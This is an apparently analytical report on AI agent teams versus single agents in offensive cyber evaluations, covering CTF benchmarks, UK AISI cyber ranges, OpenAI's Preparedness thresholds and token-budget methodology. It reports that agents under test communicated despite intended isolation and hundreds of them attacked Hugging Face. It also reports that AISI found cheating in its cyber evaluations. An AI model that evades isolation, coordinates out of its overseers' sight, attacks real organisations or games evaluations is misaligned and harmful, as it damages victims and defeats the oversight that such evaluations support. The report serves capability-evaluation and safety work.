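They tried five models in both XBow-Comp and CTFSOLVER, with these scores out of 130:

| Model | CTFSOLVER | XBow-Comp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 99 |
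| DeepSeek Reasoner 3.2 | 91 | 68 |
| DeepSeek Chat 3.2 | 88 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 | 94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 55 |

CTFSOLVER led with four of the five models, which is decent evidence that its parallel search helps. With Opus 4.6, it used about half as many tokens as XBow-Comp on the medium challenges it solved. But its lead with that model was only seven points, and one success on a hard challenge was worth five points.

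Some of the other gaps came from details of the software. XBow-Comp treated any reply without a tool call as the end of the task, so GPT-5.2 often stopped early. Gemini ran into CTFSOLVER's limit of 30 rounds per agent, sometimes when it was close to a solution.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether reference material helps. In HPTSA, giving the specialists documents about their subjects had improved the results. In this test, four of the six systems did better without their reference material, and two did worse. Several of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but Cruiser gained 15 points. It had relied so heavily on the example passwords in its material that it failed to find the right one. Specialist documents can therefore focus an agent's search on the wrong possibilities.

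### Two flaws that had to be combined

One of the 22 challenges comes closer to testing whole-system reasoning. To solve it, an agent had to combine a file upload feature with a weakness in how the website loaded its page templates. Peng and colleagues recorded how far each of the 30 runs got.

| Furthest point reached | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| Missed at least one of the flaws | 10 |
| Found them all but did not combine them | 11 |
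| Tried to combine them but made a mistake | 4 |
| Completed the attack | 5 |

Only five runs (16.67%) completed the chain, although 20 had found every flaw they needed. Finding the flaws therefore did not guarantee that an agent would see how to combine them. This is the most direct evidence from these studies on the integrator's task, but it comes from a single challenge.

Teams had no clear advantage. The ten team systems completed the attack in three of 20 runs, and the five single-agent systems completed it in two of ten. Both single-agent successes came from the ordinary coding agents.

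Peng and colleagues attribute two of the three team successes to explicit memory. LuaN1ao and SickHackShark both wrote down important discoveries and kept supplying them to the agents later in the task. Each succeeded in one of its two runs and came close in the other. In its failed run, SickHackShark worked out the whole combination but mistook its own test text for the flag. LuaN1ao realised in its failed run that it had to combine the flaws, but it had misidentified the site's programming language. Four runs are too few to establish what Peng and colleagues call a stable ability, but the logs do support the idea that writing discoveries down helps.

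They attribute CTFSOLVER's success to coincidence. One of its agents uploaded a file, and another, stuck on the template weakness, happened to pick up that clue and saw how to use it. Advocates of teams hope for this kind of exchange, but nothing in the design ensured the clue would reach the right agent.

The stronger model made a larger difference. The single-agent systems XBow-Comp, CyberStrike and Tinyctfer all failed in both of their runs with the DeepSeek model, but completed the attack reliably with Claude Opus 4.6. Tinyctfer and XBow-Comp run on software that can start helpers, so they may not have worked alone. CyberStrike is a clearer case of a single agent, because its only additional agent shortens the record when it grows too long.

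A single agent can therefore find this attack. But a researcher could easily have concluded the opposite after testing only the teams LuaN1ao and SickHackShark and these three single agents, all with the DeepSeek model, because both teams succeeded and all three single agents failed.

The challenge is still easier than the Honan case. An agent had to combine two flaws, but they were in file uploads and page templates, which are both familiar places to look and would each attract an analyst's attention. Amazon's display of four card digits, in contrast, looked harmless. Both flaws were also in the same web application, so a single agent could find them without understanding a second system.

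### A large gain for a team with a memory

*When LLMs Team Up* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of a team. The paper's system, CAESAR, has five roles. A detective collects evidence, a strategist suggests ways to use it, a general chooses a plan, executors who specialise in different kinds of challenge carry it out, and a validator checks the results. Qi and colleagues tested CAESAR on 25 tasks from a 2021 hacking competition, five from each of five categories, and ran every task five times with each of four models.

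| Category, with GPT-5 | Team | Single agent | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse engineering | 36% | 0% | 36 points |
| Memory corruption | 48% | 8% | 40 points |
| Cryptography | 28% | 0% | 28 points |
| Miscellaneous | 48% | 12% | 36 points |
| Web | 64% | 28% | 36 points |

Overall, the team succeeded in 45% of its runs and the single agent in about 10%. The other three models also did better in the team. The gains are much larger than in the other studies, and Qi and colleagues attribute them to coordination. They report giving the team and the single agent the same tools, instructions and time limits, but two differences in the experiment could explain much of the gap.

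The team ran its own commands, while a person typed in the single agent's commands and copied back the results. The person gave no advice, but both sides had a one-hour limit, so any time spent typing and copying left the single agent with less time to work. With GPT-5, the single agent's runs averaged 46 to 65 minutes, depending on the task, compared with 24 to 30 minutes for the team. Many of the single agent's failures may therefore have happened because it ran out of time. Qi and colleagues also don't report that the two sides used the same number of tokens, so the team may have done far more computing within its hour.

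The other difference is that the team's validator kept a memory from one run to the next. After each round, it scored the team's output, partly on whether the result could be reproduced and whether it had contributed to success, and saved the best material for later use. By its fifth run at a task, the team could therefore draw on four earlier attempts. Qi and colleagues describe no such memory for the single agent.

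The team's scores rose as the memory grew. In reverse engineering, it solved almost nothing in the first run and about 80% of the tasks by the fifth. In web tasks it went from about 40% to 80%, and in memory corruption from about 20% to 60% by the third run. The single agent averaged 0% in reverse engineering, 28% in web tasks and 8% in memory corruption, much closer to the team's first-run scores than to its later ones. With five tasks in a category, one task is worth 20 points, so the first run gives little sign of a large advantage for the team.

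Learning from failed attempts is still a strength, since an attacker can usually try the same target again. But a fair comparison would have given the single agent the same memory and let it run its own commands. Qi and colleagues also didn't test the team without its validator, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from checking the work and how much from dividing it among the other roles.

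Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. On one memory-corruption task, the text gives the team a 100% success rate with Grok-4, while the tables give 60%. The GPT-5 results are consistent, and a checking role with a good memory may well be useful, but the results aren't strong evidence that a divided team finds attacks that an equally equipped single agent would miss.

Qi and colleagues also tried CAESAR on a problem closer to the telephone calls in the Honan case. In each of ten rounds of conversation, a team and a single agent each tried to persuade a simulated executive to reveal three secrets. Over the ten rounds, the team obtained 14 of a possible 30 and the single agent seven. Qi and colleagues say the team was also less likely to be detected, but their table shows that the executive detected the team in six rounds and the single agent in two.

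## April to December 2026: whole attack chains on realistic networks

Most targets in the controlled comparisons were small programs or websites with one flaw each. An attack on a company usually takes many steps across several machines, and most steps depend on what the attacker gained earlier. In 2026, evaluators gave the leading models simulated company networks and asked them to carry out such attacks from beginning to end.

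These tests compared models with one another, not teams with single agents. They are still useful here because a team can add less when a single model can do more alone.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI models, had two cyber ranges by the spring of 2026. One, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. An agent would make little progress on this range if it reported a weakness and moved on, as ARTEMIS usually did on the university network.

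In April, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model was the first to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. The models were still making progress near that limit, so the institute expects a larger budget would improve the results.

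The institute then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The other range, Cooling Tower, provides further evidence of improvement. It includes operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The later version was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

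Both ranges are easier than a real network in some ways. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for intruders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. The lack of defenders also favours replication, because ten simultaneous attempts cost only money. On a monitored network, each additional attempt would also increase the chance of detection.

### How reliable each step has to be

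A simple calculation shows why long attacks are difficult. Suppose that an agent has the same probability *p* of completing each step, that the steps are independent, and that one failure ends the attempt. The probability of completing all 32 steps is then *p*^32. To finish 30% of the time, the agent needs

*p* = 0.30^(1/32) ≈ 0.963

or 96.3% reliability at each step. To finish 60% of the time, it needs 98.4%.

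| Reliability at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 3% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 72% |

On these assumptions, raising the success rate of each step by about two percentage points is enough to double the completion rate. An agent that completes nine steps out of ten would almost never finish the range, even though it would score well in a test of separate steps.

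These assumptions are false. Some steps are much harder than others, and an agent that fails at one can often try again until its budget runs out. The steps also affect one another, since a password an agent finds early may help several times later, and a wrong belief about the network can spoil everything that follows. A 30% completion rate could come from 31 steps that always succeed and one that succeeds 30% of the time.

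The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that some steps are harder than others. If every step were equally hard, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish the range in about a fifth of its attempts. Opus 4.6 finished in none of its ten attempts, which would happen only about 11% of the time at that rate. More likely, one or more difficult steps stopped it repeatedly, though ten attempts are too few to be sure.

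The calculation still shows the value of noticing a mistake. If the agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time recognises every failure and gets one more equally good try, its reliability per step rises to 99%, and it finishes the range 72% of the time instead of 3%. This could be a reason to add an evaluator, as Bouchari and colleagues did, but a single agent that checks its own results would get the same benefit.

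Handing work from one agent to another adds points at which an attack can fail. If a team hands over the work ten times, and each handover has a 97% chance of including everything the next agent needs, all ten succeed only 74% of the time. A team of specialists would have to be good enough at the individual steps to make up for that loss.

Running several copies of the same agent avoids the handovers. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, at least one of three copies would succeed up to 66% of the time.

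### Zero Energy, a network with no planted route

The Last Ones includes a deliberate route for the attacker to find. This makes progress easy to measure, but it also means that the weaknesses are meant to be used together. An agent on such a range can reasonably assume that anything odd is part of the solution. *AgentCyberRange (2026)*, a benchmark with networks of several machines, makes that assumption less useful by including services with no vulnerability, so agents also have to work out which machines are worth attacking.

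Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far, has no planted route. It simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range took five months to design, build and secure.

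The AI Security Institute published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. All three models came from OpenAI.

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra also started a twelfth run, which an unrelated technical fault cut short. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months of human work, which some news reports contrasted with those five hours, went into building the network, not attacking it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed.

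Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate, although the true rate could be somewhat below 100%. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve attempts.

The difference between the models is much larger than any effect of team structure in the controlled comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026, and by November its successors were solving a range that Sol had failed on every attempt. The institute cautions, however, that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

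### The conditions of the Zero Energy test

The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. This is reasonable in a capability test, because refusals would hide what the models can do, but members of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would not get the same results.

A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The models had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after first getting into the network, so the result is weak evidence that they could have broken in from outside. The mistake matters less for a comparison with The Last Ones, where the attacker also begins with access. In the next version of Zero Energy, the institute plans to test starting from outside and starting from inside the network separately.

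The Zero Energy network had automatic security controls but no staff to monitor it and respond. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models could have avoided detection or stayed in the network once someone was looking for them. The network is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. That leaves fewer ways in, but it also gives a single agent less to search and remember, so there is less need for a team.

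### Did the attacks depend on combinations?

Zero Energy comes closer than the earlier ranges to testing whole-system reasoning. Its builders did threat modelling, and experts reviewed the design's security, so people had already looked for ways to attack the network as a whole. The models then found attack paths the builders had not put there.

But an unplanned attack path could equally depend on a previously unknown flaw in one program, followed by routine steps, rather than on a combination of parts that are each secure on their own. The institute reported that both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. Such research could uncover either a flaw in one component or a dangerous interaction between several, and Thesis9 doesn't say which the models found.

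The distinction would affect what the result implies about dividing the work, because a specialist confined to one program could find a flaw inside it but would probably miss an interaction between programs. The models' success shows that they could find and complete a whole attack on a fairly well-secured network, but is weaker evidence that they can recognise when facts that look harmless separately are dangerous together.

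### One model or one agent

The implications of these ranges for teams depend on whether the model could start helper agents. If it worked alone, a single agent can find and complete a long attack that nobody planted, so attacks like that one don't require a team. If it could delegate to helpers with separate records, the same success might be evidence for teams.

The available accounts don't settle this. The institute's April post on Mythos Preview gives the number of attempts and the token budget but does not describe the scaffold. Its later post mentions a "simple agent scaffold", but only for a set of shorter tasks. For Zero Energy, Thesis9 reports that the models had no human help, which doesn't rule out help from other agents.

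The costs weakly suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run was not fast because many agents worked in parallel. That run cost a little over $9 an hour, and dividing each Astra model's median cost by its median time gives about $10 or $11 an hour. Many parallel agents would probably have made the fastest run's hourly cost much higher. The figures are consistent with one agent working steadily, but also with a small team of constant size.

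The safest conclusion is therefore that one model solved Zero Energy, possibly with several copies of itself running. This refutes the claim that no single model can carry out such an attack, but not the claim that no single agent can.

Even if the models did work alone, the test would not show whether a team could do better. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, so a team of the same model could only be faster or cheaper. It could plausibly be faster, since several agents could explore different parts of the network at once. GPT-5.6 Sol would be a better model for testing whether a team can succeed where a single agent fails, because it had plenty of room to improve.

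### Better at the parts than at the whole

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on both short, separate tasks and full attack scenarios. Its atomic challenges each concentrate on a well-defined problem. CyScenarioBench, by contrast, requires a model to plan an operation with several stages, carry it through and recover when something goes wrong. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these average success rates:

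| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Separate tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Separate tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Full scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Sol did well on two of the three kinds of separate task, but it completed only about a quarter of its attempts at full scenarios. Anyone who had seen only its scores on those two kinds of task would have greatly overestimated how often it could complete an operation. GPT-6 Astra more than doubled Sol's scenario score, although there was little room to improve on those two kinds of task.

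Small errors that add up over many steps could explain Sol's results. An agent that succeeds at each step 94% of the time would finish a 21-step chain about 27% of the time. This explanation fits GPT-6 Astra less well. It scored 100% on both kinds of task and still failed 41% of the time on full scenarios, so something in the scenarios must be harder than the separate tasks.

The models may be bad at joining the steps together. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, follow a branching plan or repair errors they caused. Peng and colleagues found something similar on the challenge with two flaws, where most runs that found both still didn't complete the attack.

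Another possibility is evasion, the one kind of separate task that barely improved. If many scenarios require the agent to get past security defences, a 52% success rate at evasion could explain a large share of the failures. The steps in a scenario may also be harder than the atomic challenges. The scores are consistent with all of these explanations, but only the first gives a reason to think a better integrator would help.

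GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, so most of its failures were on operations it could complete. Replication could therefore raise its score considerably without dividing the work.

Irregular argues that tests of separate tasks conceal these failures and so underestimate the risk from a model. For now, the scores suggest that such tests overestimate the risk, because a model that does better on separate tasks than on full scenarios looks more dangerous when tested only on the tasks. But Irregular's argument makes sense as a warning that these tests can miss improvement between models. Sol already scored so high on separate tasks that its successor could score only slightly higher, so the tests would have given almost no sign that the successor would be twice as good at full scenarios.

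The institute's results show a similar gap. It expects six of its shorter tasks to take human experts at least eight hours each. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. But the later version failed to finish The Last Ones in four of ten attempts, with a budget 40 times as large. The Last Ones is longer, at an estimated 20 hours, so the difference may be partly due to length, not only to the need to connect several machines.

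### Hardened products and hardened networks

Irregular's third test, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws or prepared attack routes. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for Sol. Irregular sorts the challenges by expected difficulty.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
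| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty categories are only a rough guide, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. But neither solved any elite challenges, and Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with the institute's finding that the same model solved Zero Energy, which the institute considers a hardened target, in every completed run.

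The two results are compatible if the targets were hardened in different ways. Each FrontierCyber objective targets a particular product, such as a database or a mobile phone. If that product is secure enough, the attacker has no other target to try. An attacker on a network can choose among many machines and accounts, and can use access to one to reach another. An attacker may therefore still be able to get through a network of well-secured products. GPT-6 Astra also began Zero Energy with its accidental foothold, which may have spared it the hardest part.

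If this explanation is right, an evaluator who tested only the individual products could underestimate the danger to a network that contains them. That would support analysing whole systems, but it wouldn't show that the analysis needs a team of agents.

### Agents that use each other's findings

The strongest argument for using several agents on a long attack may be that one agent's discovery can save the others work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a simple case, in which one model used progress that another had already made against the same target. This saved time and money, even though the two were not working as a team. Evaluators therefore have to restore a range fully between attempts. Otherwise a later run may benefit from an earlier one, making a series of successes weaker evidence than it seems.

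A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached on their own, often because some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Independent copies can't do this, because none of them learns from another's failures. The incident is good evidence that a large group of agents can pool what it learns during an attack on a real organisation, but it had no single-agent control. One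 agent working for as long as any of the 1,200 would have had far less computing power than the whole group, and nobody knows how far one agent would have got with the same total computing power and a record of its own failed attempts.

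## 2025 and 2026: how dangerous-capability evaluations treat agent teams

AI developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to decide how strongly to protect a model before release, and sometimes whether to continue training it. They have to estimate what a skilled attacker could do with the model. An attacker can run as many agents as they can afford, so evaluators have to choose between testing one agent and testing a team.

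The choice matters most when a model fails. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that completing a task conclusively shows that a system has a capability. But a failure doesn't show that the system lacks it, because the same model might have succeeded with more time, better tools or several agents.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The aim is to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

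A model can reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in two ways. In the first, a "tool-augmented model" finds unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and builds working attacks that exploit them, with no person involved. In the second, a model given only a general goal plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end. The High threshold is easier to reach, for example by automating complete operations against targets that are only "reasonably hardened".

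Only the first route to Critical explicitly includes tools. The rest of the wording refers only to "the model", but a language model without a scaffold can only produce text, so it couldn't carry out an attack. In practice, all these thresholds must apply to a model with a scaffold.

OpenAI's testing rules support that reading. Under these rules, evaluators should try to get as much out of the model as an adversary could, using its strongest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". The thresholds don't mention teams, but if the best available scaffold is a team, evaluators should test one. The rules also cover any agentic system that substantially extends what AI can do, and any existing model whose conditions of use change significantly. A new product for running hundreds of cooperating agents could therefore need an evaluation even if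 OpenAI had already evaluated its underlying model.

It's harder to judge how thoroughly OpenAI looks for the best scaffold. Its evaluators start with automated tests and can add "deep dives", such as work by human experts. A group of OpenAI's leaders then weighs all the evidence. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the tests. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound because scaffolds keep improving.

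### The first model rated Critical

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI left out "tool-augmented" when it restated the threshold, but explained that a model at this level has the capabilities in the threshold "with the right tools and access". The change in wording seems to make little practical difference.

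The evidence came from automated benchmarks and expert-led tests. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of this material in training, so it built another test from 20 flaws published more recently. Astra succeeded far more often on these than GPT-5.6 Sol did and wrote far fewer tokens. It also discovered and used two unknown flaws during this test. In the expert-led tests, Astra found several flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built a complete attack on each.

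These attacks combined flaws rather than parts that are each secure on their own, so they are stronger evidence of skill at exploiting software than of whole-system reasoning. OpenAI doesn't say whether one agent or several produced them. This made no difference to its decision, because a success shows what the model can do regardless of the scaffold.

OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September. The rules may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version of the framework was on the way, but the decision about Astra still relied on the two conditions from 2025.

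### Scores that rise with spending

An evaluator who tests only single agents still has to decide how many tokens each one may use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much that limit affects scores. They ran six models on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also used AISI's existing results for 71 capture-the-flag tasks and for The Last Ones, bringing the total to 12 models.

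All the models on the five main benchmarks used the same simple scaffold. Each attempt was limited to 5 to 30 million tokens on those benchmarks, 50 million on the capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones. When the record grew too long, the model summarised the older part and continued, so a single agent carried out each attempt. On the main benchmarks, the agent could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the attempts it was told whether each answer was right.

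Larger budgets helped a lot on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others. McFadyen and colleagues compared the largest budget that other evaluators typically use with their own limit:

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Limit in this study | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
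| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are unsurprising, because evaluators already use large budgets for these benchmarks. On HealthBench, however, the score barely changed even though the budget grew more than 600-fold.

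Hacking scores rose substantially with the budget. All ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the maximum budget, as were three of the five tested on The Last Ones. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing a large share of the steps.

"Still improving" is a lenient standard, though. It required the success rate to rise by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. A doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so a gain of 0.3 points was enough. Each model made five attempts at each of 71 tasks, so it could qualify with two more successes in 355 attempts. The limit was therefore still preventing some successes, but perhaps only a few.

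### Why small budgets can hide progress

Newer models usually make better use of a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues looked for three possible reasons: a newer model might solve tasks that older ones couldn't, solve the same tasks more reliably, or solve them with fewer tokens. The researchers counted a model as able to solve a task if it succeeded in at least two of five attempts, so that a single lucky success wouldn't count.

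Across the benchmarks, most of the improvement came from models solving a wider range of tasks and solving them more reliably. On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models also used fewer tokens, and their gains in range and reliability were largest on the harder tasks.

Hard tasks tend to need more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the attempts in which a newer model would show its advantage. In a hypothetical example, an older model solves 30% of a set of tasks with one million tokens and 32% with ten million, while a newer model solves 35% and 55%. The measured improvement would be five percentage points with the small budget and 23 with the large one.

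If each generation of models gains more from extra tokens than the last, a fixed token budget will miss more of the progress each time. Greater efficiency has the opposite effect, because a model that needs fewer tokens is less constrained by the budget. McFadyen and colleagues say the shortfall may grow as models advance, and recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets instead of at one.

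### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also tested whether a token budget is better used by one agent or by several copies. They either gave one agent all the tokens or split them equally among ten independent attempts, and counted a success if any attempt succeeded. The table shows averages for the six models at the maximum budget.

| Benchmark | Persistent environment | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten attempts moved ahead |
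| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | Yes | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Yes | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| TerminalBench | Yes | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | No | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| HealthBench | No | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |

In a persistent environment, the effects of an agent's actions remain, so later steps can build on earlier ones. Ten attempts helped least on the three benchmarks of this kind, and helped only near the maximum budget. One likely reason is that each new attempt has to explore the environment again. If exploring takes 500,000 tokens, ten agents with a million tokens each use half their tokens on it, while one agent with ten million uses a twentieth.

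Newer models also tended to gain less from splitting the budget on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten attempts than with one, but that test had only 12 problems, so chance could explain a small difference.

This comparison did not include the hacking tasks, but the result probably carries over to them because they also have persistent environments. David and Gervais found a large gain from running three copies of an agent. That doesn't conflict with this result, because their three copies together spent about three times as much as the single agent.

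The ten attempts shared no information, whereas a team's members can tell one another what they learn about a network and avoid exploring it ten times. The result is therefore evidence about isolated copies and doesn't show how well agents would do if they divided the work. But it suggests that in a long attack, a single agent with the team's entire budget may be the hardest alternative for a team to outperform.

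### Two mistakes an evaluator can make

Testing a single agent can make a model look safer than it is. If an agent has a 5% chance of completing an attack, five independent attempts will all fail 77% of the time, and the evaluator may conclude that the model can't do it. An attacker who makes 200 independent attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once.

OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical when the group of agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and it says that Astra wasn't involved. METR nevertheless found that the agents together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone. Nobody has shown that the group met the Critical threshold, and OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the attack. Still, the incident is a reason to doubt that a model's rating describes what a thousand agents could do. Harmful work can also be split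 into requests that each look harmless, so tests of one model may not show the limits of what several can do.

An evaluator can also mistakenly credit the division of work for a team's score that came from using more tokens or making repeated attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues' single agents gained about 12 points from a larger token budget alone. If an evaluator had compared a team using five million tokens with a single agent using 64,000, the team could have scored about 12 points higher even if dividing the work had not helped.

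Feedback can distort a comparison between a team and a single agent in the same way. On the same benchmark, submitting further answers added 25.2 points for agents that learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 points for agents that didn't. A team with a validator that tests each attack gets similar feedback. If the single agent can't test its attacks, the comparison partly measures the value of the feedback.

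A developer that underestimates agent teams could release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. Developers could also misdirect safeguards if they overestimate the value of dividing the work. For example, they might restrict software for agent teams when an attacker could do just as well by running one agent many times. Why a team succeeded doesn't affect whether the model has crossed a threshold, but knowing the reason helps predict who else could achieve the same result, and with which models.

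### Which studies used which controls

Published comparisons use four main controls to identify the cause of a gain. Researchers can put the same model on both sides, match the budgets, include repeated single-agent runs as a baseline, and check whether an attack actually worked instead of relying on an opinion about it. These five studies, described in earlier sections, used them to different degrees:

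| Study | Same model | Matched budget | Repeated single-agent runs | How success was checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| David and Gervais | Yes | Same limits, but different spending | Yes, three copies | Automatic check of the attack |
| Bouchari and colleagues | Yes, except for Claude Code | No, but they report the costs | Three tries for each of their own designs | Captured flag |
| Peng and colleagues | Yes, in the main experiment | No | Two tries for every system | Captured flag |
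| Lin and colleagues | Only for the GPT-5 systems | No, working times varied widely | No | Human review of each finding |
| Leo and colleagues | Yes | No, the team cost almost six times as much | No | Ratings by language models |

David and Gervais came closest to using all four, but they did not give a single agent as large a budget as the three copies. Tran and Kiela matched the number of thinking tokens, but on questions outside security. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones on the same total budget, but none of their agents divided the work.

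A captured flag isn't always proof of skill either, because an agent may get it without carrying out the intended attack. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators can look for cheating in the logs, as Peng and colleagues did, but that takes a lot of time.

### Elaborate teams or simple agents

Evaluators with limited time can build elaborate teams or give a simple agent a very large budget. There are good reasons for each.

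The main argument for elaborate teams is that serious attackers may build them. OpenAI's rule about using the best available scaffolds rests on this idea, since its tests are meant to approximate the most that people could get out of a model when trying to misuse it. In November 2024, AISI offered a bounty for new agent scaffolds to help it assess dangerous capabilities. McFadyen and colleagues accept that a task-specific scaffold can substantially change a model's score. They call their results a conservative lower bound and say that a different scaffold might have made better use of the extra tokens where their simple one gained little.

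McFadyen and colleagues chose a simple scaffold because others can reproduce it and use it to compare models. An elaborate scaffold may suit one model and hold another back, as XBow-Comp held back GPT-5.2 in Peng and colleagues' tests. Comparing models on such a scaffold would therefore partly measure how well each model fits it. Simple agents can also perform well, as the two ordinary coding agents did in those tests.

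Elaborate designs may also become outdated quickly. PentestGPT, for instance, was partly a way around input limits that soon loosened. An evaluator might spend months building a team to make up for a weakness that the next model doesn't have.

Nobody had designed the agents in the Hugging Face attack to work as a team, but they found a way to communicate and organised themselves. An evaluator might therefore learn something about teams without building an elaborate one, but only if the agents in the test can exchange information.

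Much of the disagreement comes from using tests for different purposes. Evaluators need a consistent scaffold to track progress from one model to the next, which favours a simple one. But to conclude that a model is below a dangerous threshold, they need to make the strongest attempt they can, and that may include using a team. OpenAI's combination of automated tests and deep dives can accommodate both kinds of test.

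The evidence so far favours a simple agent as the usual starting point. No controlled study of hacking has shown that a team dividing the work can solve tasks that a single agent with the same resources cannot. But those studies mostly used small targets, so they are weak evidence of how much a team could add on a large network.

### Keeping test agents apart

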